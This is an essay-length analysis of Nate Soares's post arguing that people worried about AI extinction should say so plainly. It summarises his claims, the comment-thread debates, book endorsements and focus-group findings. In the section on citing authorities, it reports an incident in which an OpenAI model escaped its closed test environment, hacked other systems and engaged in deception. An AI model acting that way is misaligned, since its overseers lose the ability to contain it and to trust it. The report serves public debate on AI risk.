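# Nate Soares's "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger"

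## The post and the argument it makes

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is an essay by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It went online on 27 June 2025 (UTC). Soares thinks advanced AI is on course to kill everyone. He wrote the essay for people, especially those who work on AI policy, who share some version of that fear but talk about something milder in public. He urges them to say what they believe "loudly and often".

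Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. People who worry about it are mostly thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at essentially every mental task.

Much of the dispute also concerns the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in public at a given time and still be taken seriously. Joseph Overton, a researcher at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a US think tank, came up with the idea in the mid-1990s. As Rebecca Brown recounts on an Oxford ethics blog, Overton saw little point in pressing for policies that almost no politician would back, and thought think tanks should try to move the window instead. His notion was narrower than today's looser one, which Soares and the people he argues with use. In the Mackinac Center's *Lehman Talks Overton*, the window covers only policies, and politicians stay inside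 it because they can support only what a large section of society already finds legitimate.

Soares joined MIRI in 2014 after working at Google, and became its executive director in 2015 and its president in 2023. By 2025 he was putting more effort into warning the public than into research. MIRI's 2026 newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* shows him continuing this work with a Harvard book talk and several interviews.

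MIRI made the same change. For most of its 24 years, according to its end-of-year update for 2024, it worked on the technical question of how to build AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It came to think this research was moving far too slowly. It began scaling back its own work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) in late 2020 and 2021, and moved towards communications and governance in 2023. It now holds that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier AI research.

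The book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. It came out on 16 September 2025, less than three months after the essay. They argue that developers can't specify what goals the AI systems they train will end up with, that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly conflict with human survival, and that people would lose any contest with it.

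Soares published the essay on MIRI's website and on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place and where he posts as So8res. On LessWrong it drew 531 points and 130 comments and topped the forum's list for June 2025. The forum's moderators also curated it, which is how they recommend a post to the whole readership. The writer of the curation notice regretted having been too cautious in the past and wished such a post had appeared earlier, but called the argument "only moderately convincing".

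### The essay in outline

Soares opens with two pieces of advice that he had been giving in conversation for years. The first is not to act ashamed of believing that AI will kill us all. Listeners are good at reading social cues, he writes, so treating the belief as embarrassing invites them to do the same, while treating it as a serious threat makes a serious response more likely. He originally advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". A commenter objected that listeners who don't find a belief obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty, and he later changed the phrase. In the current text, he asks speakers to keep in mind "how straightforward and sensible and widely supported the key elements are".

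The post's second piece of advice is to cite authorities. Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the field's most-cited researchers have called the danger real, so a speaker can ask a dismissive listener what he knows that these experts don't. Some commenters disliked this advice. One pointed out that policymakers constantly hear contradictory claims about AI, so a speaker who cites famous names still has to be able to explain the danger.

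As evidence, Soares describes a dinner at which an elected official turned out to be more worried about superintelligence than the other guests had dared to sound, and, at greater length, the praise that early readers had given the book. His policy example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He considers the milder style of communication useless at best, because it draws no attention to the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can sense that something is off. He thinks it has probably done harm so far.

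Soares closes the essay by asking readers to pre-order the book, keeping up the previous month's pace for another two and a half months. Pre-orders could put it on the best-seller lists, which could bring national attention. He adds that private meetings with elected officials in Washington had convinced him that the time was right for a book.

The essay both argues a thesis and promotes a book, and the endorsements serve both purposes. They are the main evidence Soares can share that plain speech works, and they give readers a reason to buy the book. MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the essay as a follow-up to the endorsements, a little below the pre-order appeal. Soares is open about the promotion (he introduces the appeal with "at the risk of pandering"), and someone who thinks his book might help prevent extinction has an honest reason to want it read. Still,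 he gathered the evidence, chose what to report and stands to gain if readers find it convincing, so it needs to be checked against evidence from people who aren't selling a book.

### The three claims

The essay is loosely built, and a numbered list of claims that Soares posted in the comments is a better guide to his argument. He was replying to a reader who pressed him on what exactly the essay was meant to establish. The reader thought the dinner story was evidence about which beliefs politicians receive well and had no bearing on how to voice them. Soares admitted that the essay made the claims on his list "at varying levels of explicitness".

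Claim 1 is that people moved by one concern often decide to talk about another, a substitute concern, perhaps because it seems more palatable. Soares's example is people who worry about the reckless race to superintelligence but talk about the use of AI to make biological weapons. The claim is empirical but hard to check, since it is about motives. An obvious reply is that plenty of people in Washington really do worry about AI-aided bioweapons. Soares answers by asking whether these people would still want to deal with bioweapons first and the race later if the whole world already agreed that the race was suicidal. He bets that they wouldn't, but somebody who expects a bioweapon attack sooner than superintelligence could honestly say yes.

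Claim 2 is that focusing on the substitute concern is "a pretty grave mistake". That is a judgement about strategy, and Soares gives six reasons for it, most of them factual:

- 2a. The substitute is often no easier to accept than the real concern, because people are often quite willing to discuss what actually worries the speaker. This is empirical, and the argument leans on it most. Where it holds, the speaker who switches to Y gives something up and gets nothing for it.
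- 2b. Raising the real concern while loudly signalling that it is shameful and weird is a poor test of 2a. This is a point about method, though it assumes as a matter of fact that listeners respond to the shame. It is reasonable as far as it goes. It also hands Soares a ready explanation for any candid conversation that goes badly, so a fair test would have to settle beforehand what counts as an unashamed attempt.
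- 2c. Talk of the substitute comes at a steep opportunity cost. An hour with a legislator on bioweapons is an hour not spent on superintelligence. How steep the cost is depends on how much worse the second danger is than the first, and on that the people in question disagree.
- 2d. The substitute risks confusing those who are trying to make sense of the situation. Also empirical: a legislator who hears only about bioweapons may well conclude that bioweapons are what the experts fear.
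- 2e. The substitute risks making enemies of allies. Someone may agree with the speaker about the largest danger and dislike the speaker's remedy for a smaller one. Whether this happens often is a factual question.
- 2f. The substitute sets off people's "bullshit detectors". Listeners notice, on this account, when what a speaker asks for is far too small for what the speaker seems to believe. This too is empirical, and psychologists could study it without any reference to AI.

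Reasons 2c to 2f don't depend on 2a. A reader who thinks bioweapons are the easier subject to raise could still accept claim 2 if the other drawbacks were large enough. But that reader would have to weigh those drawbacks against the easier conversation, and the answer might differ from one meeting to the next. The trade-off goes away only if 2a is true, so it matters a lot how listeners actually respond.

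Soares counts the dinner as an example of claim 1 and as fairly direct evidence for 2a and 2c. He cites hostile remarks about AI regulation by politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance in support of 2d, 2e and 2f. This is not much evidence for seven claims about how people behave, and Soares says he does not expect the essay to be wholly persuasive.

Claim 3 is about the speakers' psychology. Soares suspects that many people confuse a feeling, "I would be uncomfortable saying something so far from the consensus", with a prediction, "if I said it, it would go over poorly". Someone who confuses the two will be slow to learn from evidence that audiences are receptive. Soares hopes that more such evidence will help correct the error (3a), and that the attitudes people associate with the word "courage" may also be a remedy (3b). The second hope explains the title, since he thinks his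 readers lack nerve. By "courage" he means stating plainly what one believes, however politely one puts it.

Claim 3 is an empirical hypothesis, which Soares words as a suspicion. It may well be true of some people, but discomfort can also be informative. A lobbyist who has watched blunt warnings fail for ten years may have good reason to feel uneasy about the next one, and that unease might feel just like timidity.

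The reader who had pressed Soares was not persuaded, and replied that the essay left unclear which of these theses it was defending and which points were supposed to support which. If the thesis was that people should always tell politicians how the issue looks to them, whatever the Overton window, the reader thought it was obviously false, though perhaps good advice for Soares and for many people the reader knew. The numbered list is milder than that rule. It repeatedly uses words like "often" and "risks", and most of the disagreement is about how often its claims hold.

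### Earlier versions of the idea

Soares had a variant of the essay in his drafts for years, and others published related arguments before he did. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) describe an argument they repeatedly encountered in the AI safety community. On this view, stopping progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas) would be good but is infeasible, so people should push for something feasible instead. They should also be tactical about what they say, while avoiding outright lies, because extreme-sounding views would hurt their credibility on the feasible goal. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention.

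Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's commitment to keep building more powerful models only under set safety conditions. They write that many safety people endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced their private belief that in a saner world all such work would stop. As a result, others told Leahy and Alfour that wanting a stop was a minority view even among people worried about AI. They name Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest of the few people publicly calling for a stop.

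A commenter on their essay objected that most people would not call this lying, or would at most call it a lie by omission. The commenter's more substantial objection was that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 as the achievable figure, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. That seems right, and it limits the charge of lying to people who misrepresent what they would ideally want. The objection has less force against Soares, because he can grant that the $15 campaigner is honest and still ask whether the campaign works.

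MIRI had meanwhile made bluntness its policy. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, published on 29 May 2024, Gretta Duleba, the institute's communications manager, wrote that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI wanted "to shatter" the Overton window, not merely shift it. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility, but she gave three reasons for declining. First, she wrote that many organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, but nobody was making the case candidly. Second, she argued that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, she thought measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown required MIRI to communicate its full message, since legislators who only half understood the danger would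 bargain a strong law down to a weak one. Her list of projects included "a short, powerful book for general audiences".

Duleba's post already outlines claims 1 and 2f. A year later, Soares broadens the advice. Duleba's first reason for MIRI to be blunt was that other groups were bargaining, so MIRI could do the most good by speaking plainly. Soares tells the other groups to be blunt as well, which is harder to defend because that reason weakens as more groups do so. The risks also need a fuller account. Duleba accepts that policymakers may discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, but she does not discuss backlash or polarisation, which could leave other advocates worse off than if MIRI had kept quiet.

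Soares's case also differs from Leahy and Alfour's. They too call concealment a terrible strategy, but they say one should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chances of doom. Soares does not ask for that. He writes that people regularly dismiss him as an idealist in love with truth who wants to avoid facing a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, and he answers them with reports of how officials and early readers reacted. He freely uses the moral word "cowardly", but his underlying argument is about results. Someone who feels no duty to be candid in politics therefore still has to consider it, and someone who finds that candour fails with a particular audience has, by Soares's own reasoning, a reason to stop.

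## What Soares means by courage

Soares describes courage as plainly naming "what you think is the real problem", in a footnote that appears on LessWrong but not on MIRI's website. He added footnotes and long comments to explain what he meant after readers thought he was talking about manner. In another footnote, he writes that by cowardice he means "the content, not the tone or demeanor", and he grants that people who come across as arrogant or overconfident annoy their listeners and can cause a backlash.

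In the comments, Soares offers a litmus test: whether the speaker has conveyed the real core of the situation and "its direness as you perceive it". He says he isn't asking people to cause as much concern as they can. Because the test depends on the speaker's own view, someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% and says so is as courageous as someone who believes it is 95% and says that.

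Some people think disaster is fairly unlikely only because they expect humanity to come to its senses and change course. Soares thinks courage still requires them to say that humanity is currently heading for a full-fledged disaster. This seems right, since the change they expect presumably depends on somebody giving that warning.

Soares also considers the shorthand of writing as if your ideas were already inside the Overton window. He says this is close to what he means, but not exactly it. It is a useful check because speakers can imagine not being afraid to sound odd and notice what they would add.

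### Sentences that pass and sentences that fail

Soares gives six sample sentences and approves of three. In the plainest of these, the speaker calls the race towards superintelligence "ridiculously risky" and says humanity shouldn't be running it, which conveys both the core of the danger and its direness. In another, the speaker denies that the risk is tiny and tells the listener that AI is, in the speaker's view, "your most likely cause of death". This sentence meets Soares's standard mainly by conveying direness, because anyone can compare the danger with that of heart disease or a car crash.

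The remaining approved speaker is an AI developer who thinks nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and that ideally every AI company in the world should shut down, because doing the job properly would take far more time. The developer is building it anyway, expecting to do better than the next developer would. Soares calls the action "perhaps a bit cowardly" but considers the statement courageous if the speaker believes it. So a person can pass Soares's test while doing something Soares disapproves of. The listener learns how bad the developer thinks things are and that the developer is carrying on regardless, and can draw conclusions from both.

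In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask real people to say much the same thing in public. These are people who join AI labs to make AI safer, who think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course. Bagiński and Buteau want them to speak out for a ban and to explain that a saner world would coordinate to avoid building AGI.

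Soares attaches a condition about the speaker's beliefs to each of the three sentences he rejects:

- "We can all agree" that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons, from someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing. The statement is true and almost nobody would dispute it, but the speaker has left out the core. This is the substitute concern in its pure form.
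- Even if you think the chance is very small, it deserves attention because the consequences are so huge, from someone who believes the danger is substantial. This speaker may be talking about the right danger, but argues from the listener's low estimate and keeps quiet about a much higher one.
- AI companies put civilisation at risk in "some unlikely but extreme cases" and should be responsible for managing those tail risks, again from someone who believes the danger is substantial. A tail risk is an improbable outcome at the far end of the range of possibilities. The other two speakers hold something back, whereas this one calls unlikely what they privately consider quite likely.

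Someone who really puts the danger at 1% is right to call it a tail risk, so the words alone can't show whether a speaker was cowardly. This makes Soares's test easy to apply to oneself but hard to apply to others.

One commenter noticed that the approved speakers all talk in the first person, while the rejected ones press the listener to agree ("we can all agree", "it's worth focusing on"). The commenter thought first-person statements were courageous partly because they leave the listener free to disagree. This is a good observation about the samples, but speaking in the first person isn't enough to pass the test. Someone who says "I worry a lot about bioweapons" would still fail if they worried far more about something else.

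Another commenter gave a real example. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, describes an ending in which AI kills 99% of humans with a bioweapon and hunts down the survivors with drones. The commenter complained that in interviews, its writers often soften this to AI that "could move against humans" or might "end up taking over". The writers do name their core fear, a takeover, but they understate how dire it would be, because a listener could easily imagine a takeover that leaves people alive.

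### Politeness, confidence and obviousness

A speaker can be courageous in Soares's sense and still be very polite. In his sample words to a senator, the speaker first says that the senator doesn't have to agree. The speaker then gives their "best understanding of the evidence", offers to go through the reasons whenever the senator is interested, and proposes working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. This offer to cooperate also shows that Soares isn't asking people to refuse smaller measures. The speaker could help the senator with a bioweapons bill, as long as the senator knows what the speaker fears most.

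Confidence is harder to separate from courage, because the everyday word "courage" suggests it. A commenter in the thread said that the people they knew who had worked on SB 1047 would say without wavering that it was ridiculous for AI companies to lack constraints that "might help mitigate extreme risks from their work". Soares replied that this sentence had a good deal of what he calls cowardice, however firmly someone says it. If a car is hurtling towards a cliff, he wrote, it is a bit cowardly to suggest a talk about "gravity risks" instead of shouting "STOP". He also objected that the phrasing lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday. His reading of "risk" is strict (surgeons speak of high risks all the time), but his second objection is fair, because a listener can't tell from the sentence whether the speaker means one chance in a thousand or one in two.

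Another commenter illustrated the difference with two invented speeches to lawmakers. In one, the speaker admits to being unsure, then gives a 50% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence that might use nanobots to turn all matter into paperclips. In the other, the speaker is sure of everything but asks only that AI companies be regulated as much as vaccine makers, and avoids any example that might sound like science fiction. The commenter thought both were mistakes and that most people were much too close to the second. Only the hesitant speaker passes Soares's test, though passing doesn't require mentioning nanobots. A speaker can convey how bad things are without committing to a particular way for everyone to die.

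Soares wrote that a person can have courage in a position without it seeming "logically unassailable". They can be unsure of nearly every step in the argument and still know which problem worries them and roughly how much.

The overlap between courage and treating a claim as obvious caused the most trouble, and Soares made a concession on it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to Soares's original phrase, "as if they're obvious and sensible". Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of what they say, but he thought the benefit came mostly from personal confidence. When a speaker will plainly be fine with any response, the other person can relax and voice their true objections. He argued that a speaker should talk differently depending on whether listeners already accept a statement, already reject it, would accept it after a moment's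 thought, have no opinion on it, or have heard of it and feel unsure. People are more comfortable when they think the speaker understands where they stand. If the speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may take the speaker for an ideologue, and they lose a natural opening to ask why anyone would believe the claim.

Shlegeris signals which claims he expects people to accept more easily. In his experience, "AI is a huge deal" needs less persuasion than the claim that an AI might want to take our stuff. He admitted that he once got this wrong in a talk. He hoped the audience would push back but didn't make that clear enough, and a blogger criticised him for treating weird beliefs as obvious.

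Soares agreed that it is usually "helpful and kind" to keep the other person's beliefs in mind. He said his phrase had stood for two separate thoughts. One was that people worried about AI get lost in internal disputes and forget their simplest point, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with "very little idea of what they're doing". The other was that policy people "cede far too much social ground". He thinks many in Washington mistake the view of sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, for the scientific consensus and see themselves as the fringe. He believes something like "there's actually a pretty big problem here" is much nearer to consensus.

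Shlegeris's objection doesn't refute either thought, because neither requires the speaker to treat a disputed claim as settled. But both limit how far a speaker can rely on other people's authority. If Soares is right, others agree that there is a serious problem, but someone who thinks extinction is almost certain has to defend that estimate separately.

### Speakers who are unsure

The definition easily fits people like Soares, who has one overriding fear and a high estimate of the danger, but it fits everyone else less well. One commenter didn't believe the book's thesis but strongly agreed with the advice about shame. The commenter wrote that the sensible position one states plainly could be that there is "a real threat model for existential risk" and that society should do more about it; it doesn't have to be that everyone dies. The commenter suggested that people work out which position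 they have courage in and then talk about that. However, the commenter was not convinced that people should always share their concerns, and offered this only as advice on how to do so once they have decided to.

This version is easier to accept because it separates Soares's idea of courage from his view that people should speak up loudly and often. But the commenter's sample sentence might not pass Soares's own test. It says only that the danger exists and deserves more attention, which someone could also say about asteroids. A speaker who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe would be leaving out that estimate, the most striking part of their view.

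Another commenter worried that moderate wording of this kind can turn into an argument that the chance of disaster is small but the stakes are enormous, which many people have learned to distrust. Philosophers call an extreme form of this argument Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet. People hear similar pitches from conspiracy theorists and get-rich-quick schemers, and they protect themselves by ignoring all such arguments instead of working out the odds. The commenter had seen many readers of sceptical blogs assume that warnings about AI rely on this argument, and resent it as a trick.

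Soares agreed that people who retreat to the argument do a lot of damage, and he blamed the retreat on a lack of courage. He also claimed that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance is really small. Two commenters disputed this. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a well-known critic of arguments like Soares's, had put the chance at around 1%, and the other had met educated sceptics who were equally unworried. For such people, "unlikely, but worth some precautions" is the honest thing to say. Saying it would count as courageous in Soares's sense, but it would still sound like a trick to many listeners, so candour doesn't remove the argument's bad reputation.

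Soares has a theory about why people with much higher estimates also sound vague. People who argue about AI risk among themselves divide into those who put the chance of catastrophe at around 25% and those who put it above 90%. After years of that dispute, someone comes to think of themselves as uncertain. When an elected official asks how bad things look, they say they aren't sure whether the chance is 25% or 90%, and the official hears mostly dithering. Yet the same person may be quite confident that the whole situation is reckless and that the world would be better off if it stopped, and Soares thinks they should say so first.

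Shlegeris doubted that this was a big effect. He didn't know anyone who lacked the courage of their convictions for this reason when speaking to officials. Another participant guessed that people exaggerate their uncertainty mainly because they fear their real position will be unpopular. Soares replied that in his experience most people talking to officials do lack this courage, but he conceded that he and Shlegeris might be seeing different conversations or drawing different conclusions from similar ones. Everyone in the exchange was relying on private impressions. The explanation matters because putting their points in a better order would help people who are merely muddled, but those who are afraid need reassurance that the audience will listen.

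A more serious objection came from a commenter writing from the 25% perspective. The commenter said they could not honestly announce that "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what kind of stop, because in many possible futures the coalition to stop AI makes things much worse. They compared this with the Iranian leftists who confidently argued that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. The leftists were right in a sense, but the regime could end in so many different ways that the slogan turned out to be a bad one to broadcast.

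Whether to support a ban depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is without it. As an invented example, suppose a badly designed ban would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time, perhaps because a reckless government kept building the technology in secret. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without a ban at 90% should welcome even this ban, but someone who puts it at 25% should prefer carrying on. Both can think the present race is appalling and still reasonably disagree about whether to call for a stop.

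A reply in the thread said that the more cautious group tends to leave out its wish to stop. Many people worried about AI think that the situation is crazy, that obviously they wish it would stop, and that they don't want to campaign for a harmful kind of stop. Outsiders hear from them that stopping is naive and that continuing with some safeguards is the preferred strategy for now, but not that they would like to stop if it were possible. The objector admitted having sometimes done this and promised to say "I wish people just wouldn't do this" more consistently. But the objector refused to call the situation unacceptable by "normal standards of risk management", arguing that no normal standard exists for the future of humanity and that Britain and America didn't use one to decide whether to fight the Second World War.

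The objection works against the slogan "this should stop" but not against Soares's definition of courage, which is naming the problem and its severity. The slogan adds a remedy, so when Soares suggests that everyone worried could say it with confidence, he asks for more than his definition requires. Someone who thinks building superintelligence has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe can meet the definition by saying so, and by adding that they wish nobody were building it but that some ways of stopping it look worse to them than going on.

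That answer raises the question of which ways of stopping would be better. *Why We Should Talk Specifically Amid Uncertainty*, a January 2026 post that links to Soares's essay, treats courage as a matter of being specific. Its author had heard a longtime US defence official tell an audience at an effective altruism conference that they were too idealistic about policy and needed to be braver in advocating it. The post argues that backing a concrete proposal exposes people to criticism, so they avoid proposals altogether or qualify their support until it means nothing. The author would rather they published specific policies, accepted that the first versions would be wrong and unpopular, and revised them.

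This is a different virtue from Soares's, and a person can have either without the other. The post's example is a version of the Green New Deal that would expand the electricity grid alongside new data centres. It is specific and open to attack, but a politician could adopt it without having heard about extinction. The speakers Soares approves of, meanwhile, mostly name no policy that a legislator could vote on. The post's advice is useful for the objector at 25%, though, because a specific proposal would let that person speak against the race without endorsing every possible way of ending it.

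### Whether courage includes moral condemnation

The longest argument in the essay's comments began when Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called for more courage than Soares did. Miller agreed that people should share their technical judgements about AI risk, but he wanted them to share their moral judgements too, and to say that the people who lead, fund, staff and defend the AI industry are evil. His argument resembles Soares's point about "bullshit detectors". Miller wrote that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so people who claim that AI companies endanger everyone's children but stay friendly with the staff look like hypocrites. He proposed ostracising AI workers and later offering them redemption if they exposed what they had seen.

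Several replies condemned the work but not everyone who does it. The commenter TsviBT cited the Talmud and argued that not everyone who does evil things is evil. TsviBT would call people evil if they endorse the killing of humanity after reflection, but would not automatically say the same of a rising researcher at an AI lab. TsviBT wrote that calling a person evil closes off communication and makes gradual changes of mind harder, and that drawing subtler boundaries is more difficult and "more brave, if we're debating bravery here". Miller accepted that he was polarising people, but answered that a decade of open communication between AI developers and safety experts had failed, and that it would be too late to polarise anyone once the danger had arrived.

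Another commenter, Ben, believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and were morally responsible for it, but still wouldn't call most of them evil. Ben argued that someone who makes that accusation wrongly has helped to ostracise an innocent person and can't simply say "oops", and that many people who do terrible things in one setting would not do them in another. Miller called this a euphemism. Another participant disagreed, saying that "they are most likely committing a great atrocity" was hardly gentle and was more accurate.

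People inside the companies also objected. Drake, who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic and believes that this reduces the danger on balance, saw around a 25% chance that the work is a horrible mistake. Drake thought it was fair to condemn broken commitments or cowardly statements made to win favour, but unfair to treat a job title as proof of bad character when the employee doesn't expect the work to cause harm. Ben replied that people are partly responsible for consequences they failed to foresee. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, doubted that stigma would deter people like him and was appalled that the thread had turned to Nazi comparisons.

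Miller and a commenter called Knight also disagreed about whether stigma works. Miller cited the campaigns against slavery and landmines as evidence that it does. Knight thought that condemnation helps a movement once most people agree with it, but that a small movement wastes its credibility by starting too early, as militant vegans do. Miller replied that surveys already showed most people worried about AI. The demand for stigma has also spread beyond this thread. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviews Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who accuses respected figures of selling out the cause. One of them is Yudkowsky, the co-author of Soares's book, which suggests that it is hard to keep such a campaign aimed at the companies.

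Soares eventually moderated the discussion of his own post. He ruled it "squarely topical" to ask whether someone fails in courage, in his sense, if they believe it is evil to push AI towards superintelligence, because this would probably kill everyone, but avoid calling it evil out of social discomfort. He considered it a tangent to ask whether a particular contributor is evil, for instance one who disagrees about the consequences or hopes to nudge the project in a better direction. He asked people to steer away from asking in general whether AI company employees are evil, which he thought was sliding into mere controversy. He left the topical question unanswered. By his definition, the answer is probably yes for a speaker who sees the wrongness of the work as part of the core problem. But Ben, who calls the work an atrocity and doubts that most of the workers are evil, has not hidden his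 views. Nor has the developer in Soares's sample sentence, whom Miller would ostracise.

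## Whether people respond well to plain talk of extinction

Soares's advice is good only if listeners respond to plain talk better than speakers expect. He claims that listeners often accept the main concern as readily as the one speakers substitute for it (2a), that raising it with embarrassment is a poor test of whether listeners will accept it (2b), and that speakers mistake their own discomfort for a prediction of how listeners will react (3). He supports these claims with anecdotes and early praise for his book. Polls and experiments offer better evidence, though little of it bears directly on how a speaker should talk.

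### The dinner and other anecdotes

In his MIRI essay, Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was AI improving itself, becoming superintelligent and wiping humanity "completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. Soares says the guests told him afterwards how surprised they were, and that they have spoken more candidly at later meetings, with effects that seem good to him.

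The substitute concern was the worse choice with this official, whom the guests had misjudged in the way claim 3 describes. People sometimes tell Soares that officials just say what their supporters want to hear. That explanation doesn't fit the dinner well, because the guests had talked only about Iran. However, the official may have known who they were.

But the official already believed in the danger. Shlegeris objected that the story shows only which beliefs go over well, and he seems right, at least about 2b. Nobody at the table stated the main fear, either confidently or apologetically, so we can't compare how the official would react to each. The story also doesn't show how an official who had never thought about superintelligence would react. Soares was also collecting anecdotes of this kind, so he might have left out a dinner at which a guest spoke bluntly and the official changed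 the subject.

The comments contain anecdotes on both sides. One commenter had rarely if ever got a good response by talking about AI in an ashamed way, and found that it made them sound like a know-all instead of someone worried. Another argued that blunt talk can turn people against a cause, which is worse than leaving them unmoved, and brought up a tweet about a conversation with Soares that had apparently put the listener off. Soares didn't remember the conversation, but guessed that the listener might have taken his confident tone for a status game.

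### The endorsements

Soares was freer to share the responses to his book, and he reports some of the failures along with the successes.

| People approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Famous strangers, such as Obama and Oprah | Few replied to cold emails |
| Media personalities | A number said they don't really endorse books; many of these offered an appearance on their shows |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
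| Elected officials | Most declined to comment; some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People with a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry | Almost all reacted favourably and most gave a solid endorsement |

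Soares gives a count only for the national security group, and strong praise from five out of seven people is impressive for a book with this title, but the sample is tiny. Even if Soares and Yudkowsky had picked the seven at random, which they didn't, the result would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. There is no count for the people with slight connections, because the table in which the two tried to record their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". Soares couldn't recall a failure in that group but thought there had probably been a few.

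The elected officials matter most for advice about policy work, and most of them declined. At the time, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. Perhaps these members overestimated the risk of speaking out, which is the mistake claim 3 describes. Or they may have understood the risk better than Soares did.

The LessWrong curator had reservations because so much of the argument rests on how Soares and Yudkowsky sampled the praise. They had probably worked hard to get strong quotations, not representative ones. Soares replied that the endorsements would have been surprising "even if they had been maximally cherry-picked", since endorsements like these usually can't be found at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought that no respected national security figure would discuss the subject. One such sceptic, a friend of Soares's who had helped draft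 SB 1047, said the endorsements were slightly breaking their model of the Overton window. But exceptional cases don't show how a typical senator will react.

Even with better sampling, the endorsements couldn't be compared with responses to a milder book, because nobody sent the same people one. Bernanke and Fry might have praised a careful book about AI-aided bioweapons just as warmly or more warmly, or they might not have read it. An endorser also has a whole book of arguments to consider, while a legislator may hear two sentences.

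### Citing authorities

Soares's advice to cite Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs is partly a remedy for the fear of sounding eccentric, and following it can get people to listen. One campaigner writes in *Today might be my last birthday* that several things make it much easier to get people to pay attention, including the endorsements of Soares's book, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize, and a statement in which hundreds of scientists called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

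A commenter on the essay objected to any argument from authority. The commenter could judge facts and logic but not the laureates' motives, and so didn't care how many laureates held an opinion. That is too strict, because few people can check the argument about superintelligence for themselves, and the rest have good reason to ask what experts think. But experts disagree, so their opinions alone can't settle the matter.

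Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence on this, from focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The late July 2026 script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and participants stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering.

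Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it made other changes between the rounds, such as admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Company bosses may also be less credible witnesses than Nobel laureates. Still, people could reason from the incident, while from the famous names they learned only that somebody else was worried. The order of the successful script is also awkward for Soares, because it began with jobs, data centres and harm to children and only later reached the threat from AI itself.

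MIRI's own advertising has run into the same problem. In November 2026 it launched a campaign warning the public that superintelligence threatens everything we love. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, and that it leaves viewers feeling that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Caleb Biddulph replied that films like *The Terminator* have made the idea familiar, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. Seth Herd replied that any advertising is better than none. The campaign's message is about as courageous as Soares could wish, but rcc thinks a newcomer still wouldn't understand it.

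### Recruiting on other grounds

If substitute concerns were much easier to accept than the risk of extinction, campaigners should find it easier to recruit with them. An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, used to expect this. The organiser planned to recruit people for any reason and let them come to worry about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case.

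In the comments on the essay, the organiser reported that the plan had failed. The admins of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but "literally" nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser wasn't sure why, but now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all named extinction as a major reason to care.

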